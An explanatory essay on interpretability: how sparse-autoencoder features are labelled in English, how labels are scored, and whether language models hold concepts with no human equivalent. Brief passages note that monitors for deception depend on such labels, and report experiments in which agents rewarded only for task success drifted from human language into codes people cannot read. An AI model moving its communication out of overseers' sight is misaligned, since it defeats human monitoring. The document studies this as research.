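# Can natural language describe machine concepts that have no human equivalent?

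## How network features are labelled in words, and how a label can fall short

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of writing. Engineers choose its architecture and training data, but nobody writes the rules by which it reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules by studying the network's internal activity. One common method is to pick out a pattern in that activity, collect the passages of text on which the pattern appears, and give it a short English description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the method, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Networks contain far too many patterns for people to read through, so researchers increasingly use a second language model to write the descriptions.

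Labelling a feature in words assumes that English has words for whatever the feature responds to. It often will, since these networks learn from human writing. But training rewards a network for predicting text, and the network might do that partly with categories that don't match human ones, a problem called ontology mismatch. A description in familiar words could then mislead people who rely on it, such as those who monitor AI systems for deception or harmful intent and have to look for these things by name. Researchers disagree about whether such categories exist and whether words could describe them if they do.

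### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called the activation. A neuron is, roughly, a single entry in that list. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents, and its activity on a token is a number measuring how strongly the pattern is present there. A feature is a hypothesis even before anyone labels it, because researchers posit it to explain behaviour they can observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles in this respect.

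Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no visible connection, so the simplest hypothesis, that each neuron is one feature, fits poorly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, says that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found some that are polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as each feature is inactive on most inputs. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart and only one feature is active at a time. Each neuron would then respond to more than one of the three features.

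A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this overlap. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out how words enter: somebody labels the dictionary entries, and the labels of the few entries that are active together serve as a description of the whole activation. The dictionaries can be enormous. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced 16 million features from one model, although the company also admitted, as Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* reported, that many of them were active with no clear pattern.

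Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and add up linearly. Before labelling begins, this assumption limits the form a concept can take.

### The labelling loop

The standard way of writing and testing labels comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht, describes the procedure in detail. Besides the network under study, it uses an explainer, which writes the label, and a scoring model (called the simulator in the original paper), which tests it.

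1. The researchers run about 50,000 passages through the network, record the neuron's activity on every token, and keep the twenty passages on which it is most active.
2. They show the explainer such passages together with the activity on each token and ask for a short description. One of the results, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* printed, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
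3. They give the scoring model the label and some text, but not the neuron's activity, and it predicts from the label how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. They compute the correlation between predicted and true activity. That number is the label's score.

The loop is based on the idea that a good label should let a reader who knows nothing else about the neuron predict what it does. This makes a label's quality measurable without a human judge, which is why the loop could run on hundreds of thousands of neurons.

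To see what raises the score, suppose a feature responds strongly to violins and weakly to violin bows. The explainer has labelled it "violins", and the text is "the old violin bow broke".

| | the | old | violin | bow | broke | Correlation with true activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "violins" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "violins and their bows" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.9996 |

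The first step in calculating the figure in the second row is to subtract from each number the average of its row. True activity becomes −2, −2, 6, 0, −2, and predicted activity becomes −1.8, −1.8, 7.2, −1.8, −1.8. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 54. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 48 and 64.8, gives about 0.97. This is close to a perfect 1, although the label misses the response to "bow". The true value there equals the average, so it adds nothing to the sum of 54, and a label that also covers bows gains only about 0.03. If the feature had responded to "bow" as strongly as to "violin", with an 8 in both places, the label "violins" would have scored only about 0.61. Correlation drops sharply when a label misses a strong response and hardly at all when it misses a weak one. It also doesn't depend on scale, so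 a scoring model that predicted 90 instead of 9 would get the same score.

Bills and colleagues used a stricter test, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the activity predicted from its label and measured how much the network's next-token predictions changed. They divided this change by the change caused by substituting the neuron's average activity, and subtracted the ratio from 1. A label scores 0 if its predicted activity works no better than the average. This method comes closer to testing whether the label captures what the network uses the neuron for, but it takes a lot of computation. The team relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

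### What the first results showed

Most of the labels were poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had a label that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many interesting ones. Scores were lower in the later layers of the network and in larger networks. They rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised its labels, and when a more capable model wrote the labels, though people still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

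The team also labelled directions in layer 10 instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction, had it labelled and scored, adjusted it slightly to raise the score, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for neurons in the same layer, both on a mixture of strongly activating and random text. So the neuron was a bad choice of unit, and some of the failure had nothing to do with English. But the search selected for directions that GPT-4 could describe, so its success is little evidence about whether other directions can be described.

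Bills and colleagues thought that some explanations might fail because the neuron has no short description. Such a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that humans "don't understand or have words for". They offered two conjectures about where these wordless concepts could come from. A network trained only to predict text may track statistical regularities that help it predict but that people have never had a reason to notice. Or it may have learned a natural abstraction before people did, such as a family of analogous ideas in unrelated subjects. The second possibility is more hopeful, because people might be able to learn such an abstraction once it was pointed out.

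*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took the loop, which was built for neurons, and applied a reduced form of it to SAE features. GPT-4 wrote each label from five strongly activating fragments of 64 tokens, and GPT-3.5 then predicted activity on five more strong fragments and five random ones, a total of 640 tokens per feature. The test includes strong fragments because a purely random sample of that size would usually contain none, but as a result it covers a feature's weaker responses mainly by luck. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still used the same protocol. Meanwhile, labelling became much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its open-source pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, where earlier methods would have cost around $200,000.

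In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fit its label and on no others. They found frequent errors, even among the labels with the best scores.

### A mixed feature is not an unfamiliar one

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a description a person would have found, that the scoring model misapplied a good description, or that the supposed feature is noise. If none of these explains the score, the feature itself may be hard to describe, most likely because it mixes several concepts.

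A feature might be active on both the names of rivers and closing brackets in computer code. The label "rivers, or closing brackets" describes it completely, and both halves are ordinary concepts. Only the combination is odd, and superposition or an imperfect SAE could easily produce it. An unfamiliar feature, by contrast, is one whose instances the network's later layers all process in the same way, though no human concept picks out what they share.

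An explainer given twenty passages may not be able to tell a mixture from a single unfamiliar feature, because in both cases the passages have nothing obvious in common. Two other tests should help. Each part of a mixture has a good label of its own, so a better dictionary should give rivers and brackets separate entries, while an unfamiliar feature should keep a single entry. Changing a mixture's activity should also have one sort of effect in a passage about rivers and another in a passage of code, while an unfamiliar feature should have the same sort of effect in both. In practice the matter is harder to settle. A reader's comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a related difficulty: existing techniques probably cannot distinguish a network that does not store its concepts as directions from one that does so with concepts people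 cannot interpret.

Current labelling pipelines can make this worse. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters its SAE features with a language model instructed to reject any feature that mixes unrelated meanings and to be wary of vague labels such as "things" or "important words". This is sensible for building a clean set of labels, but the model can only judge whether meanings are related using concepts it already has. It would probably reject a truly unfamiliar feature along with the mixed ones, and the feature would go unreported.

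### Four senses of "no human equivalent"

Once the mixtures are out of the way, the phrase "no human equivalent" still covers several claims of very different strength.

*No single word exists.* Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses "blue" for both. English speakers still see the difference and can say "light blue". Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Xeno-Interpretability* to argue that having a representation of something is separate from having a word for it. In a LessWrong discussion, *could llms help generate new concepts in human language*, one contributor thinks it "safe to say LLMs have concepts that we do not". If that means only that some features have no word of their own, it is a weak claim, because people also have concepts with no single word, such as "references to the 1980s".

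*No short description exists.* The feature follows a rule that a person could state, but the rule's exceptions and special cases don't fit in a ten-word label and might need a page. How much detail is enough depends on the purpose, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue about explanations in general. A rough account can be enough for a crude intervention, but not for guaranteeing a system's behaviour. Even a long description may not give any understanding. One could in principle list every internal state in which the feature is active, but the list wouldn't help a reader understand the feature.

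*People could grasp it only after training or new experience.* No description in existing words, however long, would convey the concept to a reader today, but examples or practice might. Number words are a rough analogy. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), people without them struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a numerate culture. They lack a tool that other people pick up in childhood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this possibility seriously enough that one of them wrote a companion paper on teaching machine concepts to humans.

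There might be machine concepts that no human could grasp, however much they were taught. Philosophers discuss this idea through thought experiments. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) mentions the language of God or of advanced extraterrestrials, which might represent features of reality that human languages cannot, but warns that this picture is less clear than its intuitive appeal suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture on the other side, that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases. They argue that explaining networks mechanistically is hopeless without this principle, which is a reason to hope it is true but isn't evidence for it.

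Writers on the subject often shift between these claims. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish their thesis from milder uses of "alien", such as a system with superhuman abilities, or a scientific idea that nobody would have thought of but everybody can follow once they hear it. Yet they define an alien concept as one with no adequate counterpart in the human "conceptual repertoire". Because a repertoire can grow, this wording includes concepts that people could learn as well as those they never could. The two kinds require very different evidence. An explainer's failure to find a good label shows, at most, that it found no short description. To show that people could never learn a concept, somebody would have to try to teach it, and then explain why every other way of teaching it would fail too.

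### Four views

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* argues that the vocabulary of any language contains thousands of abstractions that earlier generations worked out. On one view, a network that learns from text also learns these abstractions, so words or combinations of words should be enough to describe what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues hold that a network may also contain distinctions that cannot be translated into words, even if researchers could locate and manipulate them.

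Others propose extending the language. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) starts from the claim that human and machine concepts overlap only in part, and that even those that seem shared would differ on closer inspection. It proposes coining new words that people and machines can both use. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers train such a word into a model and have the model explain it in English. The fourth view is that prose itself is the problem. Huang and colleagues, whom Atkinson and Feucht quote, found English labels so open to interpretation that they suggested using an existing formal language, such as a programming language, instead.

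## The view that ordinary language is enough

People who think ordinary language is enough expect that, for any given feature, some phrase or paragraph can describe what it responds to. Their case depends on where networks get their categories, whether different learners tend to arrive at the same ones, and how well a long description can make up for a missing word.

### Learning from human writing

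A language model learns by predicting what people wrote, and people write in terms of the categories they think with. A model will predict the rest of a sentence about a dog better if it has learned that dogs are animals and that they bark, so human categories are among the most useful regularities in the training data. For this reason, even Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that networks may contain distinctions nobody can translate, expect a large overlap with human meanings. They add that further training on human instructions and preferences should increase the overlap.

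In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's LLaMA3-70B on a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and has to supply the word ("Earth's natural satellite" should give "moon"). They gave the model some worked examples and then a new description of an everyday object. It produced the exact word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. They then tested whether the internal states the model formed from the descriptions were related to one another as the concepts are for people. For comparison they used FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

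| Comparison with people | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of how similar two words are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Choosing the same odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting objects into human categories such as food | 90.6% | 77.9% |

The odd-one-out figure is less impressive than the others. Guessing would score 33%, and disagreement between people limits the best achievable score to about 68%. The states also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and scale.

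In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons in Pythia, a family of small open models. For each concept, they collected 400 sentences that contained it and 1,000 about other things, and they called a neuron an "expert" on the concept if its activity separated the two sets well enough. They then measured how similar two concepts were by how much their experts overlapped. Across 1,000 word pairs, this measure correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.79 in the largest, while agreement between people was 0.84.

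The expert neurons also reflected human hierarchies of concepts. Of the neurons that were experts on all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal". In ten such families, the figure ranged from 32% to 76%, while it stayed below 15% in the control comparisons.

However, both teams chose the concepts in advance from human vocabulary. Their results are good evidence that networks have many of our concepts, but very little evidence about whether they have others. A network could get every score above and also contain many features that nobody could name. For instance, the expert test can show that a neuron separates sentences about cats from other sentences, but not what else the neuron responds to.

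Pierucci and colleagues think this bias affects the whole field. Researchers usually start with a property they can name and then look for it. Even when they let an algorithm find the features, they tend to judge the results by whether people can label them. So the features they find may look familiar because of how they search.

The mismatches that Xu and colleagues found mostly involved human concepts that the network represents poorly. The model did worst when people had chosen the odd one out by colour or texture. These cases provide no evidence about machine concepts that people lack.

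Xu and colleagues also studied only models trained purely to predict text, and the Pythia models were trained the same way. Developers now commonly add a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model starts this later training with the categories it learned from human text, but the reward doesn't specifically favor keeping them.

### The same world, the same categories

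The argument from human text only covers systems that learn from people. A more ambitious argument, known in AI alignment as the natural abstraction hypothesis, holds that the structure of the world leads a wide range of capable learners to certain categories, whatever they learn from. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers children's word learning as a reason to believe something like it. A child can pick up a new word from a handful of examples. Those examples are far too few to single out one meaning among all possible ones, so the child must have narrowed the candidates down before hearing the word.

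Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem about when one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's. It concerns two idealised learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the predictions with hidden variables, called latents, and Alice's may look nothing like Bob's. A latent Λ is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

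- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two parts carry no further information about each other, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature of both (redundancy). Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other (mediation).

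The theorem guarantees that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, his latent must contain any information they share. That includes Alice's latent, because she can recover it from either variable. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

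This guarantee requires Alice's latent to be natural, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and hers must be recoverable from whichever he uses.

The result also holds when its conditions are only approximately met, as they always are in real cases. Suppose the two parts are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, and the concept is whether most flips in a batch land heads. The two batches usually give the same answer, but not always. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer, where one bit would mean both answers were equally likely.

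To apply this to labels, let the network be Alice and the reader be Bob. If a feature is a natural latent, the reader's own concepts already determine it, and no feature of that kind could be wholly foreign to people. But the assumptions are demanding:

- The two must make the same predictions. A network that has picked up a regularity nobody has noticed will predict some things that people can't.
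- The reader's latents must account for everything that links X₁ and X₂. A person who lacks the relevant concept is likely to fail at exactly this.
- They must agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the first place.
- A natural latent must exist. For many pairs of observables there isn't one, even approximately.

The first two assumptions weaken the argument most, because they come close to taking for granted that the reader isn't missing anything. Even if every assumption holds, "a function of Bob's latent" could be an extremely complicated function. The theorem guarantees that the reader has the information, but it doesn't limit how long that information would take to spell out. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They also think that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural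 latents, though they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

### Do real networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is the best-known claim that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reasoned that images and captions are both projections of the same world. Each further task a network has to perform rules out some ways of representing that world, and a larger network is more likely to be able to represent it in whichever way works best.

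Their main test used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image and its caption, they found the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other, while the weak ones varied. Xu and colleagues later found the same pattern among 67 language models. Those that gave the right word in over 70% of cases clustered together.

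*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Some similarity measures score unrelated representations highly when activations have many more dimensions than there are test items, and here there were up to eight times as many. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their images, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data could produce.

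Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. One standard measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

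Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) have since disputed how much even the overlap in neighbours shows. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, they searched for each model's nearest neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the average overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently. They also found that agreement rises as language models improve but levels off among recent ones.

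*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because agreeing on ten neighbours out of millions is a much stricter test than agreeing on ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues accept that the test gets stricter but think full convergence would have to pass it. Their case is strengthened by the fact that agreement held up as the collection grew when both models had learned from the same kind of data.

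Researchers also disagree about whether the shared structure is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items into one tree for each model, using the shortest possible set of links, and counted the links that two models' trees had in common. This overlap also grew with capability after Gröger and colleagues' correction, but it weakened when the links had to match in length as well.

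The loss of agreement on distances matters little for labels, because a label mainly has to group the right things together. The finding about detail is a bigger problem. If all models group cars with cars, that supports the label "cars", but the models may still divide cars up differently, and an unfamiliar feature might well lie at this finer level.

A deeper objection is that these experiments mostly compare networks with other networks. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction while people still lacked it. They describe electronic noses, which register a chemical as a pattern of responses over time across many gas sensors. Two such systems could group smells in nearly the same way even if no person could tell those smells apart.

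Defenders of convergence can answer that people learn in the same world, so they should converge too. Huh and colleagues cite studies that match networks' internal states to brain activity, and Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA's states predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the same objects. But these comparisons, like the ones with similarity ratings, concern things people already recognise. People also have their own senses, memory limits and purposes, any of which could keep them from making a distinction that is useful to networks.

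It also matters what the networks are converging on. *Reality and Practice* accepts the experimental findings but argues that the endpoint in Huh and colleagues' mathematics is a record of which things occur together in the data, which needn't be reality itself. The LessWrong essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* similarly takes the target to be the statistics of the "human-scale world". If that is right, English should be better able to describe the networks' features, because people have words for much of that world. But convergence would also be a weaker argument, because much of the agreement would come from training on data that people produced or selected, which the argument from human text already relies on.

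### Describing what has no word

Even if a network has a category that matches no human one, a phrase might describe it, just as "references to the 1980s" describes a concept that has no word of its own. This view is close to the effability thesis in philosophy, that for every thought, any natural language has a sentence that expresses it.

The reverse-dictionary experiment gives this view some support. LLaMA could usually find the exact word from a short definition, and different definitions of the same thing worked. Scrambling the word order made the results worse, so the model was combining the words and not just matching keywords. However, every concept tested already had a word, which had presumably appeared many times in the model's training data. Recognising a familiar concept from its description is much easier than learning a new one that way.

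Pierucci and colleagues object that there are far more possible distinctions than usable descriptions. A layer with N possible states has 2^N possible properties, one for every way of dividing the states into those that have the property and those that don't. With 1,000 states, there are about 10^301 properties. There are only about 10^235 strings of 50 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so nearly all these properties have no description of that length.

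As they acknowledge, though, nearly all of the properties are arbitrary, and no network would use them. Even OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features is tiny by comparison, so there are easily enough descriptions for every feature. The question is whether the features that training produces have short descriptions. There is some reason to hope so, since a feature that helps a network with text it hasn't seen before must follow some regularity. But a rule that is short when written in terms of the network's other features could still be very long in English. One way to find out is to turn activations into text and try to rebuild them from the text alone, as researchers now do with natural language autoencoders.

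Colour is a more worrying case for this argument. The network knows this human concept only through descriptions. LLaMA 3 learned from over 15 trillion tokens of text, which must include a great deal about the colours of things, yet its representations differ most from people's on colour. Xu and colleagues compare this to people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. If that much text doesn't fully convey a human concept to a machine, a paragraph may not convey a machine's concept to a person. However, Xu and colleagues built the model's representations from short definitions, which often leave out an object's colour. Some of the gap may come from those omissions, and a fuller description might have closed it.

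## The view that some machine concepts cannot be translated

A long description can make up for a missing word only if readers already have the concepts it uses. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a language model may use some distinctions that people have neither a word for nor the concepts to describe. They don't mean new combinations of familiar things, such as a mermaid, which anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand without ever having seen one.

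### Dividing up what a model represents

Pierucci and colleagues use M, the model-native semantic space, for the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Part of M is the human-interpretable semantic space, H, which contains the distinctions that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The rest is the xeno-semantic space,

X = M \ H,

where the backslash means "M without anything in H". The members of X are xeno-representations. Suppose a model had just four features: one for refusing a request, one for plural nouns, one for French text, and one that nobody could interpret. H would contain the three familiar features and X would contain the other one. A human concept that the model doesn't represent at all belongs to neither set.

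These definitions don't imply that X contains anything, and Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether it does. Their general reason for suspecting that X isn't empty is that nothing in a network's architecture restricts it to distinctions people understand. Mathematicians have proved that networks, including the transformers behind language models, can approximate a very wide range of functions to any precision. These theorems require conditions such as continuity, but they don't require that people understand the functions. However, they only establish that suitable weights exist, not which weights training will find, and they would also hold for a model whose every feature was familiar.

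A more specific reason applies to models that developers train to cooperate with one another. Such training favours messages that help the other models, whether or not people can read them. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that started with human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for completing the task. In other experiments, the agents' code changed how they represented the things they were communicating about. Unfamiliar features could plausibly arise this way. Still, an unreadable code isn't necessarily evidence of an unfamiliar concept, because a code can also express familiar ones.

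### Why published features look familiar

If networks can represent so much, it may seem odd that nearly everything researchers report finding in them has a familiar name. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. They answer that researchers mostly look for what they can already name. For example, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations, on examples they have already labelled with that property. Even the definition of a feature can start from a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature associated with a concept as a structure in the activations that predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it. This definition has no obvious place for a distinction that nobody has a concept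 for.

Methods that start without labels can introduce the same bias later. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) grouped tokens that produce similar activations and had a language model name each group in two to six words. The instructions included "Do not label it merely as an unknown concept." The names were used to inspect the groups and match examples, and were never given to the paper's classifiers. But anyone who browsed the names would see only familiar concepts, whatever the tokens in each group had in common.

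To see how strong the effect could be, suppose a network has 700 familiar features and 300 unfamiliar ones. A search that starts from human labels can find only the 700 familiar ones. A search without labels might find all 1,000. If researchers then keep 90% of the familiar features and discard 90% of the unfamiliar ones as noise, they publish 660 features, of which 630, or 95%, are familiar. If the network had no unfamiliar features, both searches would produce only familiar ones. The familiarity of published features is therefore weak evidence about what else the network contains.

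This is a good reason not to conclude that X is empty, but it isn't evidence that X contains anything. The paradox is also less striking than it sounds, because searches without labels turn up a lot that nobody can name. Bills and colleagues, for example, got a high-scoring label for only about one neuron in 300. Defenders of xeno-representations could point to the other neurons, although mixed features, noise and weak explainers might be the only reasons those neurons lack high-scoring labels.

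Searching for human concepts can also make H look bigger than it is. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which label, and even when the activations contain the information, the model may not use it. A concept the model doesn't use isn't in M, so it isn't in H either. Researchers check for memorising by giving the probe random labels and seeing whether it learns those equally well. They check for use by removing the information and measuring whether the model's performance changes.

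Even a concept that the model does use may be only part of how it represents something. For example, researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by adjusting a single direction in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### More properties than descriptions

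Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that possible distinctions outnumber descriptions. It goes as follows:

1. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. It can be in English, mathematics, computer code or a mixture of these.
2. Anyone could in principle list all such strings, starting with the shortest and going alphabetically within each length. Every string then has a number (1, 2, 3 and so on), which is what mathematicians mean by calling the strings countable.
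3. Each string describes at most one property, so the properties that have a description are countable too.
4. A property of the network's internal state separates the states that have it from those that don't, so it amounts to a set of states.
5. If there are infinitely many states, a theorem of Georg Cantor's shows that the sets of states are not countable. Some properties therefore have no description.

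Cantor's proof takes any numbered list of properties and constructs a property missing from it. In the table below, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are states and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are descriptions. Each entry shows whether the state has the property described.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | **yes** | no | yes |
| d₂ | no | **no** | yes |
| d₃ | yes | yes | **yes** |
| New property | no | yes | no |

The new property reverses each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from d₁'s property on s₁, from d₂'s on s₂, and so on through the whole list. This recipe is finite, but it isn't a description in the language, because it relies on a complete account of what every description describes, and the language can't contain that account. If it did, the new property would be on the list and would have to differ from itself.

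Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have only finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that every property then has a description in principle, since one could list the states that have it. But most properties have no short description. A state made up of 10 bits can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. Each value either has a given property or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Specifying an arbitrary one takes about 1,024 bits, one for each value. A few properties have much shorter descriptions, such as "the first bit is 1", but fewer than one in 1,000 can have a description of under 1,014 bits, because there are too few strings that short.

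For a 10-bit state this is still manageable, because 1,024 bits is only 128 bytes. But each extra bit in the state doubles the number of bits needed. An activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, has 65,536 bits, so specifying an arbitrary property of it would take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ bits, a number with 19,729 digits.

### From possible properties to real features

The argument is valid, but it covers mathematics and code as well as English, and it would also apply to a language that machines invented for themselves, as long as its expressions were finite. It therefore can't show that machines have concepts that they can express and people can't.

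It also concerns all possible properties, while a trained network computes only some of them, and anyone with access to the network can specify those. For example, a researcher can specify when a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activation of 4,096 numbers is active by writing down one weight for each number and a threshold. The feature is active when the weighted sum of the numbers exceeds the threshold. At 16 bits per weight, this description takes about 8 kilobytes. One of the descriptions that Pierucci and colleagues give as an example, "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t", works in the same way. More complicated features may need more of the network's weights, but the complete file of weights is a finite description of everything the network computes.

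Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, discusses a similar counting argument about facts. For every real number there is the fact that it is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences. He calls the simple version "a bit too quick", because a sentence such as "I'll have another one of those" can express different facts on different occasions. He doubts that this helps much with real numbers, since it is hard to see how anyone would point to most of them. Context helps a great deal with features, however, because a researcher can isolate a direction in the activations and refer to it directly.

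Hofweber also distinguishes two kinds of ineffable fact. A *de facto* ineffable fact is one that people can't state only because they lack the time or memory. For example, anyone could state the distance between two particular grains of sand, but nobody has time to state the distance between every pair on Earth. A *completely* ineffable fact is one that people couldn't think or state even with unlimited time and memory. For real networks, the counting argument establishes at most the *de facto* kind, because a real network is finite. People could say whether any particular state has an arbitrary property, and would only lack the time to do this for every state.

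It is also unclear whether every set of states counts as a property. Hofweber (2005), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, contrasts the view that properties exist independently of language with the view that they are "mere shadows of predicates", so that talk about properties only generalises over what a language can say. Someone who held the second view could accept Cantor's theorem about sets but deny that it shows there are a huge number of inexpressible properties. Hofweber argues, though, that even this view can allow for properties that present-day English can't express.

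Pierucci and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't settle which properties a trained model represents. This greatly weakens the counting argument, since nearly all the properties it counts are ones that no network would use. However, being able to specify every feature doesn't put them all in H, because 8 kilobytes of weights wouldn't help anyone understand what a feature is for.

### What counts as an adequate concept

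Whether a feature belongs to H or X depends on whether people have an "adequate" concept for it, but Pierucci and colleagues never define "adequate", and their examples suggest different meanings. They invent nine kinds of representation that might exist within a single model, beginning with the "Echoid", which makes it more likely that words far apart in a text share some feature of their spelling. They say that this regularity "can still be completely described in human terms". If so, the Echoid is strange but translatable, because people can describe it adequately and lack only a reason to care about it.

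Another feature invented by Pierucci and colleagues comes closer to supporting their view. It is active on a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which an apparently important object turns out to be part of the background. A person would probably call this "expectation violation". Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model might be tracking something more exact, which the phrase only approximates. That is possible, but if the label is too broad, the natural next step is to find cases of violated expectations on which the feature stays inactive and revise the label to exclude them. The example does not imply that such revisions would never succeed.

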